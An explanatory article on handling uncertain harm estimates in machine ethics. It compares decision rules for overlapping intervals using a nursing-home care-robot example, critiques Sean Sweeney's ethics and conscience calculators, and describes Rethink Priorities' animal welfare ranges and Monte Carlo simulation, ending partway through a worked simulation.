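# Uncertain harm estimates in machine ethics: bounds, confidence intervals and calibration in automated moral decisions

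## Harm estimates, their intervals and the rules for choosing between them

Machine ethics is the attempt to build moral considerations into how a machine chooses its actions. The name dates from 1987, and researchers began holding meetings on the subject in the mid-2000s. The machines range from care robots and self-driving cars to programs that advise judges on bail. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as a ban on deceiving a patient. Others make a numerical estimate of the harm each available action may do and choose the action with the lowest estimate.

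Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, observe that most existing systems either treat the outcome of an action as certain or maximise expected utility. Maximising expected utility means scoring every possible outcome, weighting each score by its probability and choosing the action with the best average. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, write such a procedure out for an action *a*:

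U(*a*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ P(cᵢ) · P(eⱼ | cᵢ) · u(*a* | cᵢ, eⱼ)

Here P(cᵢ) is the probability of a circumstance, such as a pedestrian on the road ahead. P(eⱼ | cᵢ) is the probability that a moral directive, such as protecting pedestrians, takes priority in that circumstance, and u is the utility of the action given both. For each action, the machine multiplies these three values for every combination of circumstance and directive and adds up the products. It then chooses the action with the highest total.

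Nobody knows these inputs exactly. Sensors make errors in measuring distance, data on injuries are limited, and people disagree about how to weigh a fright against a fracture. A careful designer therefore gives the machine a range for each harm, say 0.1 to 0.6, rather than a single figure. But the range may be wrong, and when the ranges of two options overlap, it is not obvious which option does less harm.

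### The parts of a harm estimate

A harm estimate is usually a product:

harm = probability × severity × moral weight

Suppose a care robot is on night duty in a nursing home, and a resident who is unsteady on her feet wants to go to the toilet. The robot can steady her while she walks there (option A) or bring her a bedpan (option B). Harm is measured in broken wrists. The engineers put the chance of a fall on the walk between 10% and 30%, with a best estimate of 20%, and the harm from a fall between one and two broken wrists, with a best estimate of 1.25. Multiplying the two lower bounds and the two upper bounds gives option A an expected harm of 0.1 to 0.6. Multiplying the best estimates gives 0.25, if the severity of a fall is unrelated to its likelihood.

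Option B involves no fall. It will, near enough with certainty, humiliate her, so the probability is 1 and the severity is one humiliation. What remains open is how much a humiliation counts against a broken wrist. The home's ethics committee settles on something between 0.2 and 0.4, best estimate 0.3. (All these figures are invented, and the chance of a fall is far too high for a real robot.)

The two ranges look similar but have different causes. A's range comes from factual uncertainty, because nobody knows how often residents fall or how badly they hurt themselves. Logging a thousand assisted walks would narrow it. B's range comes from moral uncertainty, or doubt about which moral weights or theory are right, so no amount of data on bedpan use would narrow it.

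Severity is partly a matter of fact, such as how many bones break, but putting different injuries on one scale involves a judgement about what matters. Kolker and colleagues point out that a system which scores an injury at −10 and a death at −100 treats ten injuries as equal to one death, which does not match intuition. The formula from Upreti and colleagues has a related weakness. It expresses moral priority as a probability, so the total alone doesn't show whether a change came from new facts or from a new moral priority.

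Philosophers disagree about whether moral uncertainty calls for a range at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes the view that what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about the facts, but not on their doubts about the principles. Opponents reply that nobody has direct access to the true principles, so people have to act on their uncertain beliefs. Many of these opponents want to average over moral views much as one averages over facts, because a 49% chance of an atrocity should weigh more than a 51% chance of a slight wrong. Averaging needs a common scale, though, and rival theories may not share one. The committee assumed that they do when it gave its estimate of "0.2 to 0.4 of a broken wrist". A designer can hardly avoid taking a position, since leaving the weight out of the program has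 the same effect as setting it to one.

### Four kinds of range

A harm estimate of "between 0.1 and 0.6" can mean several things. For example, a commuter might time 36 bus rides and find that they average 34 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes (roughly how far a typical ride's time is from the average).

Bounds are a lower and an upper value that a quantity must lie between if the stated assumptions hold. If the route takes 18 minutes at the speed limit without stops, and the company abandons any run after 70 minutes, every completed ride lasts between 18 and 70 minutes. These bounds give no information about which durations in that range are more likely.

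A 95% confidence interval for the bus's long-run average is about 32 to 36 minutes. The 95% describes the method that produced the interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) defines confidence intervals as intervals that contain the true value in a known proportion of repeated samples. If a thousand commuters each timed 36 rides and calculated an interval the same way, about 950 of their intervals would contain the true average, but we can't tell from this whether this commuter's interval is one of them.

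To say "the average lies in this range with 95% probability", she needs a credible interval, which combines the data with a prior belief. If a neighbour had led her to expect an average of 30 minutes, give or take 2, combining that belief with her 36 rides would give a credible interval of about 31.4 to 35.0 minutes. A different prior belief would give a different interval.

To decide when to leave the house tomorrow, she needs a prediction interval rather than a confidence interval. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the length of a single future ride, and hers runs from about 22 to 46 minutes. Timing more rides would narrow the confidence interval towards a point but barely change the prediction interval, because single rides vary however well she knows their average.

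People very often mistake a confidence level for the probability that the true value lies inside a particular interval. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, showed psychology students and researchers in the Netherlands a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and asked which of six statements followed from it. None did, but 59% of the researchers and 58% of the first-year students, who had not been taught statistical inference, accepted that the true mean had a 95% chance of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six statements. Critics have objected that some of the six are defensible on a looser reading. This objection weakens the overall score more than it does the finding about the 95% chance.

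The mistake can be harmless, because some priors give a credible interval with the same endpoints as the confidence interval, but other priors give a different one, as the commuter's two intervals show. A designer who enters a published confidence interval into a machine as a statement of probability has adopted a prior without examining it. That prior matters more when data are scarce, as they often are for serious harms.

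Any of these ranges can also rest on bad assumptions. Researchers can check stated probabilities for calibration, which means that they match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance will happen. Researchers measure calibration by grouping many forecasts by their stated probability and counting how often the predicted events happened, so they can't establish it from a single decision.

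### Five responses to overlapping ranges

In the nursing home example, walking the resident to the toilet (A) has an estimated harm of 0.1 to 0.6, with a best estimate of 0.25. Giving her a bedpan (B) has an estimated harm of 0.2 to 0.4, with a best estimate of 0.3.

| Rule | Figure for A | Figure for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.25 | 0.30 | A |
| Worst case | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
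| Hurwicz mix, 20% on the high end | 0.20 | 0.24 | A |
| Hurwicz mix, 50% on the high end | 0.35 | 0.30 | B |
| Interval dominance | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | no ranking |
| Abstention | none | none | a person or a safe default decides |

Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. If the best estimates are such averages, A has the lower expected harm, by 0.05.

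The worst-case rule selects the option whose highest plausible harm is lowest, which is B. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) defines the rule for gains, so the signs flip for harms. This version compares the worst *expected* results over all the probabilities that the evidence allows. The 0.6 for option A is an expected harm, because it already includes the chance of a fall. The worst actual outcome of the walk is a fall that does as much damage as two broken wrists, a harm of 2. The rule becomes a comparison of worst outcomes only under complete ignorance about the probabilities.

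The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is a compromise that scores each option by a weighted average of the two ends of its range. *The Hurwicz Decision Rule’s Relationship to Decision Making* explains that the weight trades pessimism off against optimism. If the high end has weight *h* and the low end has the rest, option A scores 0.1 + 0.5*h* and option B scores 0.2 + 0.2*h*. The scores are equal at *h* = 1/3, and A's is lower below that value and B's is lower above it. A weight of one half therefore picks B, although expected harm picks A, because the rule ignores the best estimates, and A's is only 30% of the way up its range while B's is in the middle.

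Interval dominance is a stricter rule, under which one option beats another only if its highest harm is below the other's lowest. If the harms range from 0.1 to 0.6 for one option and from 0.2 to 0.4 for the other, neither beats the other, because 0.6 is above 0.2 and 0.4 is above 0.1. The rule can miss a better option when the ranges overlap only because both harms depend on the same unknown. For example, two routes to the toilet might cross a floor that may be wet, with harms of 0.10 to 0.50 for the shorter route and 0.15 to 0.55 for the longer one, which always adds 0.05. The ranges overlap, but the shorter route is better however wet the floor is. Troffaes therefore removes any option that another beats in every state of the world before he applies a rule. He also describes a sharper test, called maximality, which uses the range of the difference between two options.

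The remaining option is abstention, where the machine passes the case to a person or to a safe default. Some philosophers think a method that leaves options unranked leads to paralysis, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* counts the ability to represent options as incomparable as one reason for using ranges. Whichever view is right about belief, a machine on night duty must still act when its options are unranked.

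Handing over can also lead to harm, because the resident may get up alone while she waits for the night nurse. Abstaining case by case can also go wrong over a series of cases. The same encyclopedia entry describes a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga about two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. The expected value of each bet could be anywhere from −10 to 15, while refusing is worth zero, so someone who declines any bet she cannot rank against refusing may decline both, even though taking both would have won her 5 for certain. Elga first concluded that no rule for choosing between ranges could forbid refusing both bets, but he later acknowledged that one kind of rule does.

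A designer must also decide when the machine should hand a decision over to the nurse. Suppose it does so whenever an action's chance of serious harm exceeds 10%. The machine would then take two independent actions that each carry a 6% risk, even though the chance that at least one of them does serious harm is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6%. If a single action carried both risks, the machine would hand the decision over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem for moral risk thresholds in general, along with the simpler objection that any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

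### Averages against worst cases

A formal argument supports choosing by expected harm. If judgements about which options are permissible satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a utility scale on which the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. One condition is that if an action is right supposing it rains, and right supposing it does not, then it is right. Few people want to deny this, although the condition fails in some theories of risk aversion.

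For machines, there is a more practical argument based on repetition. Over 10,000 nights like this one, option A would do about 2,500 units of harm and option B about 3,000, so a home that always chose B, the bedpan, would accept 500 extra units for the sake of caution. I think this is the best argument for the rule, but it depends on the estimates being right. Repetition evens out luck but doesn't correct a mistaken estimate. If A's true figure is 0.5, robots that choose it for its supposed advantage of 0.05 will do 5,000 units of harm.

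In a coin example from Troffaes, the chance of heads is known only to lie between 28% and 70%. Among the bets on offer, one pays 4 on heads, one pays 4 on tails, one pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and one pays 2.35 either way. The tails bet has the best average if the chance of heads is below 40%, the 3-and-2 bet if it is between 40% and two thirds, and the heads bet if it is higher. Picking a single probability from the range therefore also decides which bet comes out best. Expected harm also gives great weight to tiny chances of enormous harm, and it can't account for the idea that recklessly endangering someone wrongs her even when she comes to no harm.

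The worst-case rule doesn't require choosing a single probability. If the bounds hold, option B guarantees an expected harm of at most 0.4, however likely falls are, and option A does not. This guarantee is a good reason to use the rule when every copy of a machine would repeat the same error.

The main fault of choosing the option with the lowest upper bound is that it ignores the rest of the range. Suppose one option has a harm between 0 and 0.41, with a best estimate of 0.05, and another has a harm between 0.39 and 0.40. The rule picks the second option, which is almost certainly far worse, to avoid a possible extra harm of 0.01. It also penalises the options people have studied least, because limited evidence produces wide ranges. If applied to possible outcomes instead of estimates, the rule would forbid driving a friend to the airport, because the drive might kill a pedestrian.

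In the coin example, the worst-case rule takes the guaranteed 2.35, although that bet never has the best average, whatever the chance of heads. Choosing at random between the tails bet, with probability 20%, and the 3-and-2 bet, with probability 80%, would yield 2.4 on average whichever way the coin lands. A machine may not have this option. Kolker and colleagues exclude randomised choices from their system, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

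### The choice of rule

The harm ranges for the walk and the bedpan are the same whichever rule is used, but the recommended action changes with the rule, so the intervals alone can't settle the choice. Troffaes concludes that the right criterion depends at least on the decision maker's goals, and when the stakes are harms to other people, those goals are moral ones. Minimizing expected harm means letting the resident walk, which risks a fall but spares her the humiliation of the bedpan. Under the worst-case rule, she is given the bedpan to limit the harm a fall could do. Better measurement might separate the ranges and remove the disagreement, but while they overlap, someone has to decide how much caution she is owed.

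It is not obvious whose attitude to risk the robot should follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Lara Buchak that a decision made on someone's behalf should follow that person's own attitude to risk. On this view, the robot should let a resident walk if she would rather risk a fall than use a bedpan. Luc Bovens has argued that people may reasonably be more cautious when deciding for someone else than when deciding for themselves, so a robot built on his view could bring her the bedpan.

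## The ethics calculator: putting bounds on moral weights

A robot's moral weights have to be written down as numbers before anyone can decide how cautious it should be. An early program that did this was Jeremy, whose name recalls the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe it as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. The user names each person an action would affect and picks labels for how pleasant and how likely the effect would be. Jeremy turns the pleasantness label into a whole number from −2 to 2 and the likelihood label into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two, adds up the products for everyone affected and recommends the action with the highest total. A fuller formula from the same team also multiplies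 by how long the pleasure lasts.

Suppose one action is very likely (0.8) to give a neighbour something somewhat pleasurable (1), and another is somewhat likely (0.5) to give her something very pleasurable (2). The totals are 0.8 and 1.0, so Jeremy recommends the second action. But if "very likely" covers anything from 0.65 to 1 and "somewhat likely" anything from 0.35 to 0.65, the first action scores between 0.65 and 1.0 and the second between 0.7 and 1.3. Jeremy reports a tie only when two totals are exactly equal, so the user never learns that the ranges overlap. Anderson and colleagues count strict arithmetic as an advantage of machines over people, who tend to estimate, but that advantage shrinks when the inputs are themselves rough estimates.

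The team moved on from Jeremy's theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. Their later programs weigh several duties against each other. A more recent project still uses a sum, but tries to solve the same problem by giving rights a very heavy weight.

### Weights set by feel

Sean Sweeney, who trained as a ceramic engineering researcher and posts on LessWrong as sweenesm, began publishing his "ethics calculator" in 2023. He meant it for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It lists more than 30 kinds of "value change", including a death, physical pain, damaged property, false information and acting against one's conscience. For each option, the program assigns a weight to every change it would cause and adds up the weights. Value means net positive experience, but violations of rights also count as large losses in themselves.

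Sweeney chose the relative weights informally to match his ethical intuitions. He planned to adjust them by running the calculator on many situations and looking for recommendations he considered crazy. He left the handling of uncertain inputs to future work. He also warned readers who tried an unfinished version of the code not to trust its outputs.

Each level on his pain scale has ten times the weight of the level below, and he tentatively equates a year of pain at level 7 with the value of a life. Slight uncertainty about the level therefore makes the result very uncertain. If a pain is equally likely to be at level 4, 5 or 6, its average weight is 3.7 times the weight of level 5, because level 6 adds far more than level 4 takes away.

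In 2024, Sweeney proposed a second system, the "conscience calculator", after noticing that his first procedure could recommend torturing one person if this brought enough happy people into existence. The new system limits what an AI can do while pursuing some other goal. It assigns weights to breaches of conscience, such as lying, stealing and killing. The AI chooses an option that involves no breach or, if every option involves one, the option with the lowest total weight.

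In early 2025, Sweeney, writing as sweenesm, suggested running Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions for AI models, at least six times on each model to establish confidence intervals for the scores. He later added that Scale AI, one of the test's makers, reports such intervals on its website. Repeated runs wouldn't work for his moral weights, because a fixed formula gives the same answer every time. A weight that someone chose by feel isn't estimated from a sample of data, so it needs bounds instead of a confidence interval.

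### The weight of a right to life

The weight that matters most in Sweeney's system is the one for violating someone's right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − *hc*) / (1 + 9,999*h*)

Here *h* is how far the person is "in harm's way", from 0 for someone completely safe to 1 for someone whom a hazard will reach unless another person intervenes. Culpability, *c*, is how far the person is responsible for being there. One unit of weight is roughly the value of a typical life. Killing a completely safe bystander counts as 1,000,000, and killing a blameless person who is already fully in harm's way counts as 100. Sweeney justifies the difference on the grounds that people should accept their bad luck instead of shifting it onto others.

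Sweeney admits that he hasn't worked out how to assign exact values of *h* and *c*, so a machine would have to work with ranges. Suppose *c* is set at 0.5 and *h* could be anywhere between 0 and 0.01. Sweeney did not carry such a range through his equation, so the figures below are a new calculation from his formula.

| Value of *h* | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 90,900 |
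| 0.005 (midpoint) | 19,600 |
| 0.01 | 9,850 |
| Average over 0 to 0.01 | 46,100 |

The last row treats every value of *h* in the range as equally likely:

average = (1 / 0.01) ∫ w(*h*) d*h*, from *h* = 0 to *h* = 0.01

The average weight is more than twice the 19,600 that the formula gives for the midpoint of *h*, so the midpoint result is a poor best estimate. The weight falls steeply near zero, losing half its value by *h* = 0.0001, and then flattens out. The tenth of the range closest to zero supplies just over half of the average, while the midpoint lies on the flat part of the curve. By Jensen's inequality, when a curve bends upwards, the average of its outputs is higher than the output for the average input.

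The midpoint gives the median weight, since half the values of *h* lead to a higher weight and half to a lower one, but a machine that minimises expected harm needs the average. For example, a rescue might be certain to save one life, worth 1 unit, but have a 1 in 30,000 chance of killing a bystander whose *h* lies in this range. The machine would go ahead if it used the midpoint, which puts the expected harm to the bystander at 0.65 units, but not if it used the average, which puts it at 1.54. Taking the halfway point between the two bounds on the weight would be even worse, because it gives about 505,000, eleven times the average.

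Culpability hardly matters in this range. At *h* = 0.01, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the weight only from about 9,900 to 9,800, whereas at *h* = 1 it lowers the weight from 100 to 0. A designer who wanted to narrow the bounds on a bystander's weight should therefore focus on *h*.

By the end of 2024, Sweeney had reinterpreted the equation as a "conscience weight", proportional to how bad someone with an ideal conscience should feel about the act. He also set *h* to at least 0.001 for anyone whom another person could put in harm's way, even with great difficulty. He did this to reflect how far people should expect such dangers, but it also removes the steepest part of the curve. If *h* runs from 0.001 to 0.01, the equation gives 17,800 at the midpoint and averages 24,600 over the range, so the average is now about 1.4 times the midpoint value instead of 2.4 times.

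The revision also lowers the weight for people who create the danger. Someone who is extremely careless keeps a weight of at most about 3, someone who forms a bad intention in the moment 0.01, and someone who planned the harm 0.001. Letting a typical person die has a weight of 1. An AI that could take control of a badly distracted driver's car would therefore swerve it into a barrier to protect four pedestrians, but not to protect one.

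Sweeney handles uncertainty about intent by averaging the moral weights. If an AI is 50% confident that someone acted with bad intent and 50% confident that the person was only careless, the person's weight is 1.505 (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 3). Averaging the weights rather than the inputs is correct for a machine that minimises expected harm. With these weights, the AI would have to be about 67% confident of bad intent before it could kill the driver to save one pedestrian.

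His treatment of uncertain damage is more worrying. When it is unclear how much damage an attack could do, he suggests finding the level that the damage has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding, and using that level to limit how much force the AI may use against the attacker. But that level will usually be higher when the AI knows less about the attack, which would allow it to use more force.

The revisions also suggest how uncertain the weights are. Sweeney's first version gave a deliberate attacker's right to life a weight of 1, which is a hundred to a thousand times the later figures. He also corrected a constant in a companion formula for property, which cut the weight of property fully in harm's way by a factor of 100. Bounds that reflect this uncertainty would probably span several powers of ten.

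### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

The simplest way to carry bounds through a calculation is interval arithmetic. It replaces each number with a pair of bounds and follows these rules, where all the bounds are positive:

- [*a*, *b*] + [*x*, *y*] = [*a* + *x*, *b* + *y*]
- [*a*, *b*] − [*x*, *y*] = [*a* − *y*, *b* − *x*]
- [*a*, *b*] × [*x*, *y*] = [*ax*, *by*]
- [*a*, *b*] ÷ [*x*, *y*] = [*a*/*y*, *b*/*x*]

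If *c* is 0.5 and *h* is between 0 and 0.01 in the right-to-life equation, the term 1 − *hc* lies between 0.995 and 1, and 1 + 9,999*h* lies between 1 and 100.99. Dividing gives a weight between about 9,850 and 1,000,000, which matches the table.

If the inputs lie within their bounds, interval arithmetic gives bounds that are certain to contain the result. However, those bounds can be much too wide, because the rules treat each appearance of a quantity as a separate unknown. If *w* lies between 1 and 3, then *w* − *w* is zero, but the subtraction rule gives a range from −2 to 2. Mathematicians call this the dependency problem. It did not widen the bounds in the right-to-life equation, where *h* appears twice, because a higher *h* lowers the top of the fraction and raises the bottom, and both changes lower the weight.

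Comparing ranges of expected harm can mislead a machine that is choosing between two options. Suppose a delivery robot has a 4% chance of knocking someone over on one pavement and a 5% chance on another, and its designers put the moral weight of a fall, *w*, at between 1 and 3. The expected harms are 0.04*w* and 0.05*w*, so they range from 0.04 to 0.12 and from 0.05 to 0.15. Interval dominance can't rank the pavements because these ranges overlap, even though the first pavement has the lower expected harm for any weight between 1 and 3. Subtracting the second range from the first doesn't rank them either, because the result runs from −0.11 to 0.07.

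But the first pavement is better whatever moral weight a fall has. Simplifying before putting in the bounds shows this, because 0.04*w* − 0.05*w* = −0.01*w*, which lies between −0.03 and −0.01. A machine can get the same result by drawing many random values of *w* and using each one to calculate both harms, as some models for comparing charities do.

In the nursing home example, the harm estimates for both routes across the possibly wet floor depended on the same uncertain fact. Options should share doubts about moral weights even more often, since a designer normally sets one weight for each kind of harm and applies it to every option. Some of the overlap between the options' harm ranges then doesn't reflect real doubt about which option is less harmful.

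The trick doesn't work when the options threaten different harms. If the second pavement carries a 5% chance of breaking a shop window, with weight *v*, the robot has to compare 0.04*w* with 0.05*v*. The first pavement is better only if a fall counts less than 1.25 times as much as a broken window. The designers therefore need bounds on the ratio of the two weights, and people may find a ratio easier to judge than either weight alone.

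### Choosing by the probability of being best

When the ranges of several options overlap, Sweeney suggests that the AI could weight each option by the probability that it is the best one. He also suggests some randomness in an AI's choices, partly to make it less predictable to hostile AIs. An AI that combined the two ideas would, about 70% of the time, choose an option that had a 70% chance of being best.

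Even the probability is easy to get wrong. In the delivery example, the first pavement is certain to be better, but if the robot treats the two harm ranges as unrelated and every value in them as equally likely, it will calculate only a 69% probability that the first pavement is better. It would then choose the worse pavement on about three trips in ten.

The more serious fault is that the probability of being best doesn't depend on how much worse one option might be than the other. Suppose one option is certain to do 1 unit of harm, while another has a 90% chance of doing 0.9 units and a 10% chance of doing 100. The second option has a 90% chance of being best, but its expected harm is 10.81 units. The expected-harm rule and the worst-case rule often disagree, but here both choose the first option. An AI that picked at random, in proportion to each option's probability of being best, would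 do about 9.8 units of harm on average.

Sweeney reasoned in a similar way in a forum comment about how to donate $2,000. He supposed that the money would save one life if spent on malaria prevention and an expected eight lives if spent on preventing human extinction, but that the second figure might be too high and should perhaps be 0.8. Since malaria prevention does better on some of the possible estimates, he concluded that even strict expected-value reasoning supports giving it part of the money. This doesn't follow, because if 8 and 0.8 are equally likely, the average is 4.4 lives, and giving everything to preventing extinction still has the highest expected value. There may be other good reasons to split a donation, such as a dislike of risk.

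He did limit the rule for overlapping ranges to decisions in which the options don't differ in how they violate rights, which would keep it away from the gravest choices. But he later pointed out that almost any action carries some small risk of violating someone's rights, so the limit is hard to apply.

### Prospect theory in place of expected value

Sweeney also doubts that an AI should always maximise expected value. He imagines a bet with a 1% chance of living for a trillion years and a 99% chance of dying tomorrow. The expected lifespan is ten billion years, but he would refuse the bet because he has only one life. He suggests that cumulative prospect theory will probably lead to better decisions in at least some cases, but he doesn't specify when to use each method.

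The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory in 1992 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. People tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and a loss affects them more than an equal gain. They also tend to give small probabilities too much weight.

This last feature is awkward for Sweeney's example, because it makes the 1% chance more attractive. With the typical values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, a 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If Sweeney has 50 years left to lose, the possible gain scores about 2 billion and the possible loss about 66. Prospect theory would tell him to take the bet. (The estimates come from gambles for money, so nobody should lean on them at a trillion years.)

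He can justify his refusal more simply by keeping the averaging and putting a limit on how much extra years are worth. If a trillion years is worth less to him than a hundred times the life he has left, the bet has a lower expected utility than refusing.

The argument from having one life is also weaker for a machine that repeats the same choice over thousands of nights, like the robot in the nursing home. But each resident still has only one life, and may object to being harmed by choices that turn out well on average. Prospect theory describes people's habits, including their mistakes, so a designer would need a separate argument for building those habits into a machine that puts other people at risk.

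### A blurred threshold between minor and major pain

The conscience calculator sorts breaches into two levels and compares options on the lower level only if they tie on the upper one. No number of lower-level breaches can therefore outweigh a single upper-level one. For example, stealing from millions of people ranks as better than one murder, provided the thefts don't lead to anything worse. Causing someone minor pain belongs to the lower level and causing major pain to the upper level, so moving the boundary between them can change which option ranks as better.

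Sweeney accepts that the boundary is uncertain and proposes to blur it. For example, an AI might be 1% confident that an hour of pain at level 4 is above the boundary, 55% confident for level 5 and 99% confident for level 6. It would then count 55% of the weight of an hour at level 5 as an upper-level breach and the other 45% as a lower-level one.

This compromise has an odd result. At level 4, the AI places 1% of the pain's weight at the upper level, where any amount, however small, outweighs everything at the lower level. An hour of level 4 pain would therefore be worse than stealing from any number of people, although the AI is 99% confident that the pain is minor. The blur moves the boundary down to the mildest pain about which the AI has any doubt, instead of softening it.

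A designer could tell the AI to ignore probabilities below, say, 5%, but this would bring back a sharp boundary at the new cutoff. Letting the upper level trade against the lower one at a fixed rate would also solve the problem, but would give up the strict ranking that was the purpose of having levels.

Sweeney partly answers this by applying the strict ranking only to harms that are "sure things" and allowing trade-offs for mere risks, since people accept driving even though it may kill someone. A 1% doubt about the boundary could count as a risk in this sense, but he has not said how certain a harm must be to count as sure. Treating this doubt as a risk is also strange, because there may be no doubt about how much the pain will hurt, only about whether pain of that kind should count as major.

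### Tying the variables to the world

One reader of the calculator's code objected that it was "a bunch of hard-coded suggestively-named variables" with nothing to connect them to reality. The reader thought it would be better to work on getting an AI to connect its ethical reasoning to reality from the start. Sweeney replied that the first general AI systems probably won't be able to work out a consistent ethics, but that if a person does it first, the AI can connect the calculator to its own picture of the world later. He has since described how a weaker AI might look at a situation, identify the possible breaches and estimate the numbers for the formulas.

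The reply answers only half of the objection. A current language model could easily read a description of a street and return a value of *h* for each pedestrian, but nobody could check that value the way engineers can check a forecast of how often pedestrians are hit. No count would show that someone is 0.5% "in harm's way" in Sweeney's sense, because that fraction partly expresses a view about how much protection the person deserves. Bounds on *h* can't be calibrated until someone defines *h* in terms of observable things.

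The moral weights have no such test either, but intuitions can limit them. Sweeney believes that they could vary only within limited ranges before the calculator gave obviously counterintuitive results. Each firm judgement about a case sets a bound. If it is wrong to kill a safe bystander to save five people, killing the bystander must weigh more than 5 lives. If an ambulance may speed to save one patient despite a one in ten million chance of killing a pedestrian, the weight must be below 10 million. These bounds allow Sweeney's figure of 1,000,000, but they also allow 1,000.

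Harder cases would narrow the range, but people disagree about them, and Sweeney uses the same intuitions to choose the weights and to judge the results. Another reader suggested an outside check, comparing the calculator's weights with the damages that civil courts award for different injuries. Sweeney had looked only at criminal sentences, and he didn't expect his first version to match civil damages particularly well. The comparison would still be useful, because courts award different sums for similar injuries, and a designer could start from the range of those awards.

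## Charity and animal-welfare models: carrying ranges through by simulation

Charities that want to compare work for animals with work for people need a weight for a hen's pain. They can't get one from court awards, because animals can't claim damages. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has tried to derive such weights from studies of animals, and in 2023 it published a range for each of 11 farmed species. It also uses weights of this kind in a model to compare charitable funds and recommend how to divide money between them.

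Staff choose the program's inputs and pay out the money themselves, but they follow its result closely. According to Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions*, the model determines how the organisation's Cross-Cause Fund divides its donations. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round paid out more than $700,000 according to the recommended split. Staff could still have withheld a payment that looked absurd, whereas a resident can't count on anyone checking a care robot's decisions in this way at night.

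### From animal studies to a range

A welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare an individual can have. Rethink Priorities assumes that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally, whoever has them. It measures the result in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy human life lost.

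Suppose a chicken's welfare range is 10% of a person's. In a conventional cage the bird is half as badly off as it could be, and in a cage-free barn a quarter as badly off. If the good and bad halves of each range are the same size, moving to the barn averts 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 DALYs per bird per year.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pain directly. The researchers therefore searched the literature for more than 100 traits that might go with more intense feelings, such as parental care or the ability to drop a habit that no longer earns a reward. They built several models that turn these traits into a welfare range, discarded some and combined the rest by simulation. They then adjusted for how fast each species may experience time and for the probability that it is sentient, meaning that it can feel anything at all. Three of the published results, on a scale where a person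 is 1, are:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

These ranges are closer to credible intervals than to confidence intervals, because they depend on the researchers' beliefs about sentience and about which models to trust. They are also very wide. With the published figures for chickens, the move to the barn averts between 0.0005 and 0.22 DALYs per bird per year.

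The median can be a poor summary of such a range because expected harm depends on the average. One version of the table in the project's technical document, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, gives shrimp a median of 0.029 but an average of 0.19, more than six times as high. Most of the simulated values are close to zero, but a minority near or above 1 pull the average up.

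The team later turned the project into a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, says the basic method didn't change, but some of the numbers did. The book puts the average for shrimp at 0.27. It also gives a 10% weight to a model in which all sentient animals have equal welfare ranges. The team had left that model out in 2023 because it might look rigged in the animals' favour.

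The 2023 weights combine the chance that an animal feels nothing with the intensity of its feelings if it has any. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* separates the two in the current cross-cause model, which the organization launched in May 2026. A 50% chance that a chicken suffers as much as a person and a certainty that it suffers half as much both average 0.5, but a cautious donor may want to treat them differently because only the first involves risk.

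The new model draws on thousands to millions of simulations of each fund's effects, but most of its inputs are still single figures rather than ranges. It handles disagreement about moral weights mainly by running 14 "worldviews" (bundles of moral and factual assumptions) and giving each a share of influence over the split.

### Monte Carlo simulation

An earlier cross-cause model, which Rethink Priorities released in 2023, used Monte Carlo simulation. This method assigns each uncertain input a probability distribution, then repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those distributions. Unlike interval arithmetic, which keeps only the ends of each range, it accounts for how likely the values in between are.

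Suppose an egg company wants to know how much harm one design of cage does in a year. It multiplies three quantities, each with a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom (the figures are invented):

- The number of injured hens is between 100 and 1,000.
- The severity of an injury is between 0.03 and 0.3 of the worst year a hen can have.
- The moral weight of a hen's worst year is between 0.1 and 1 of a person's worst year.

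Each quantity follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Doubling the middle value is then as likely as halving it. If the three quantities are independent, the simulation runs as follows:

1. Draw a random value for every input, say 450 hens, a severity of 0.06 and a weight of 0.8.
2. Multiply them, which gives a harm of 21.6 units.
3. Repeat with fresh draws until there are 100,000 results.
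4. Sort the results and read off the 5,000th and the 95,000th, which are the ends of the 90% range.

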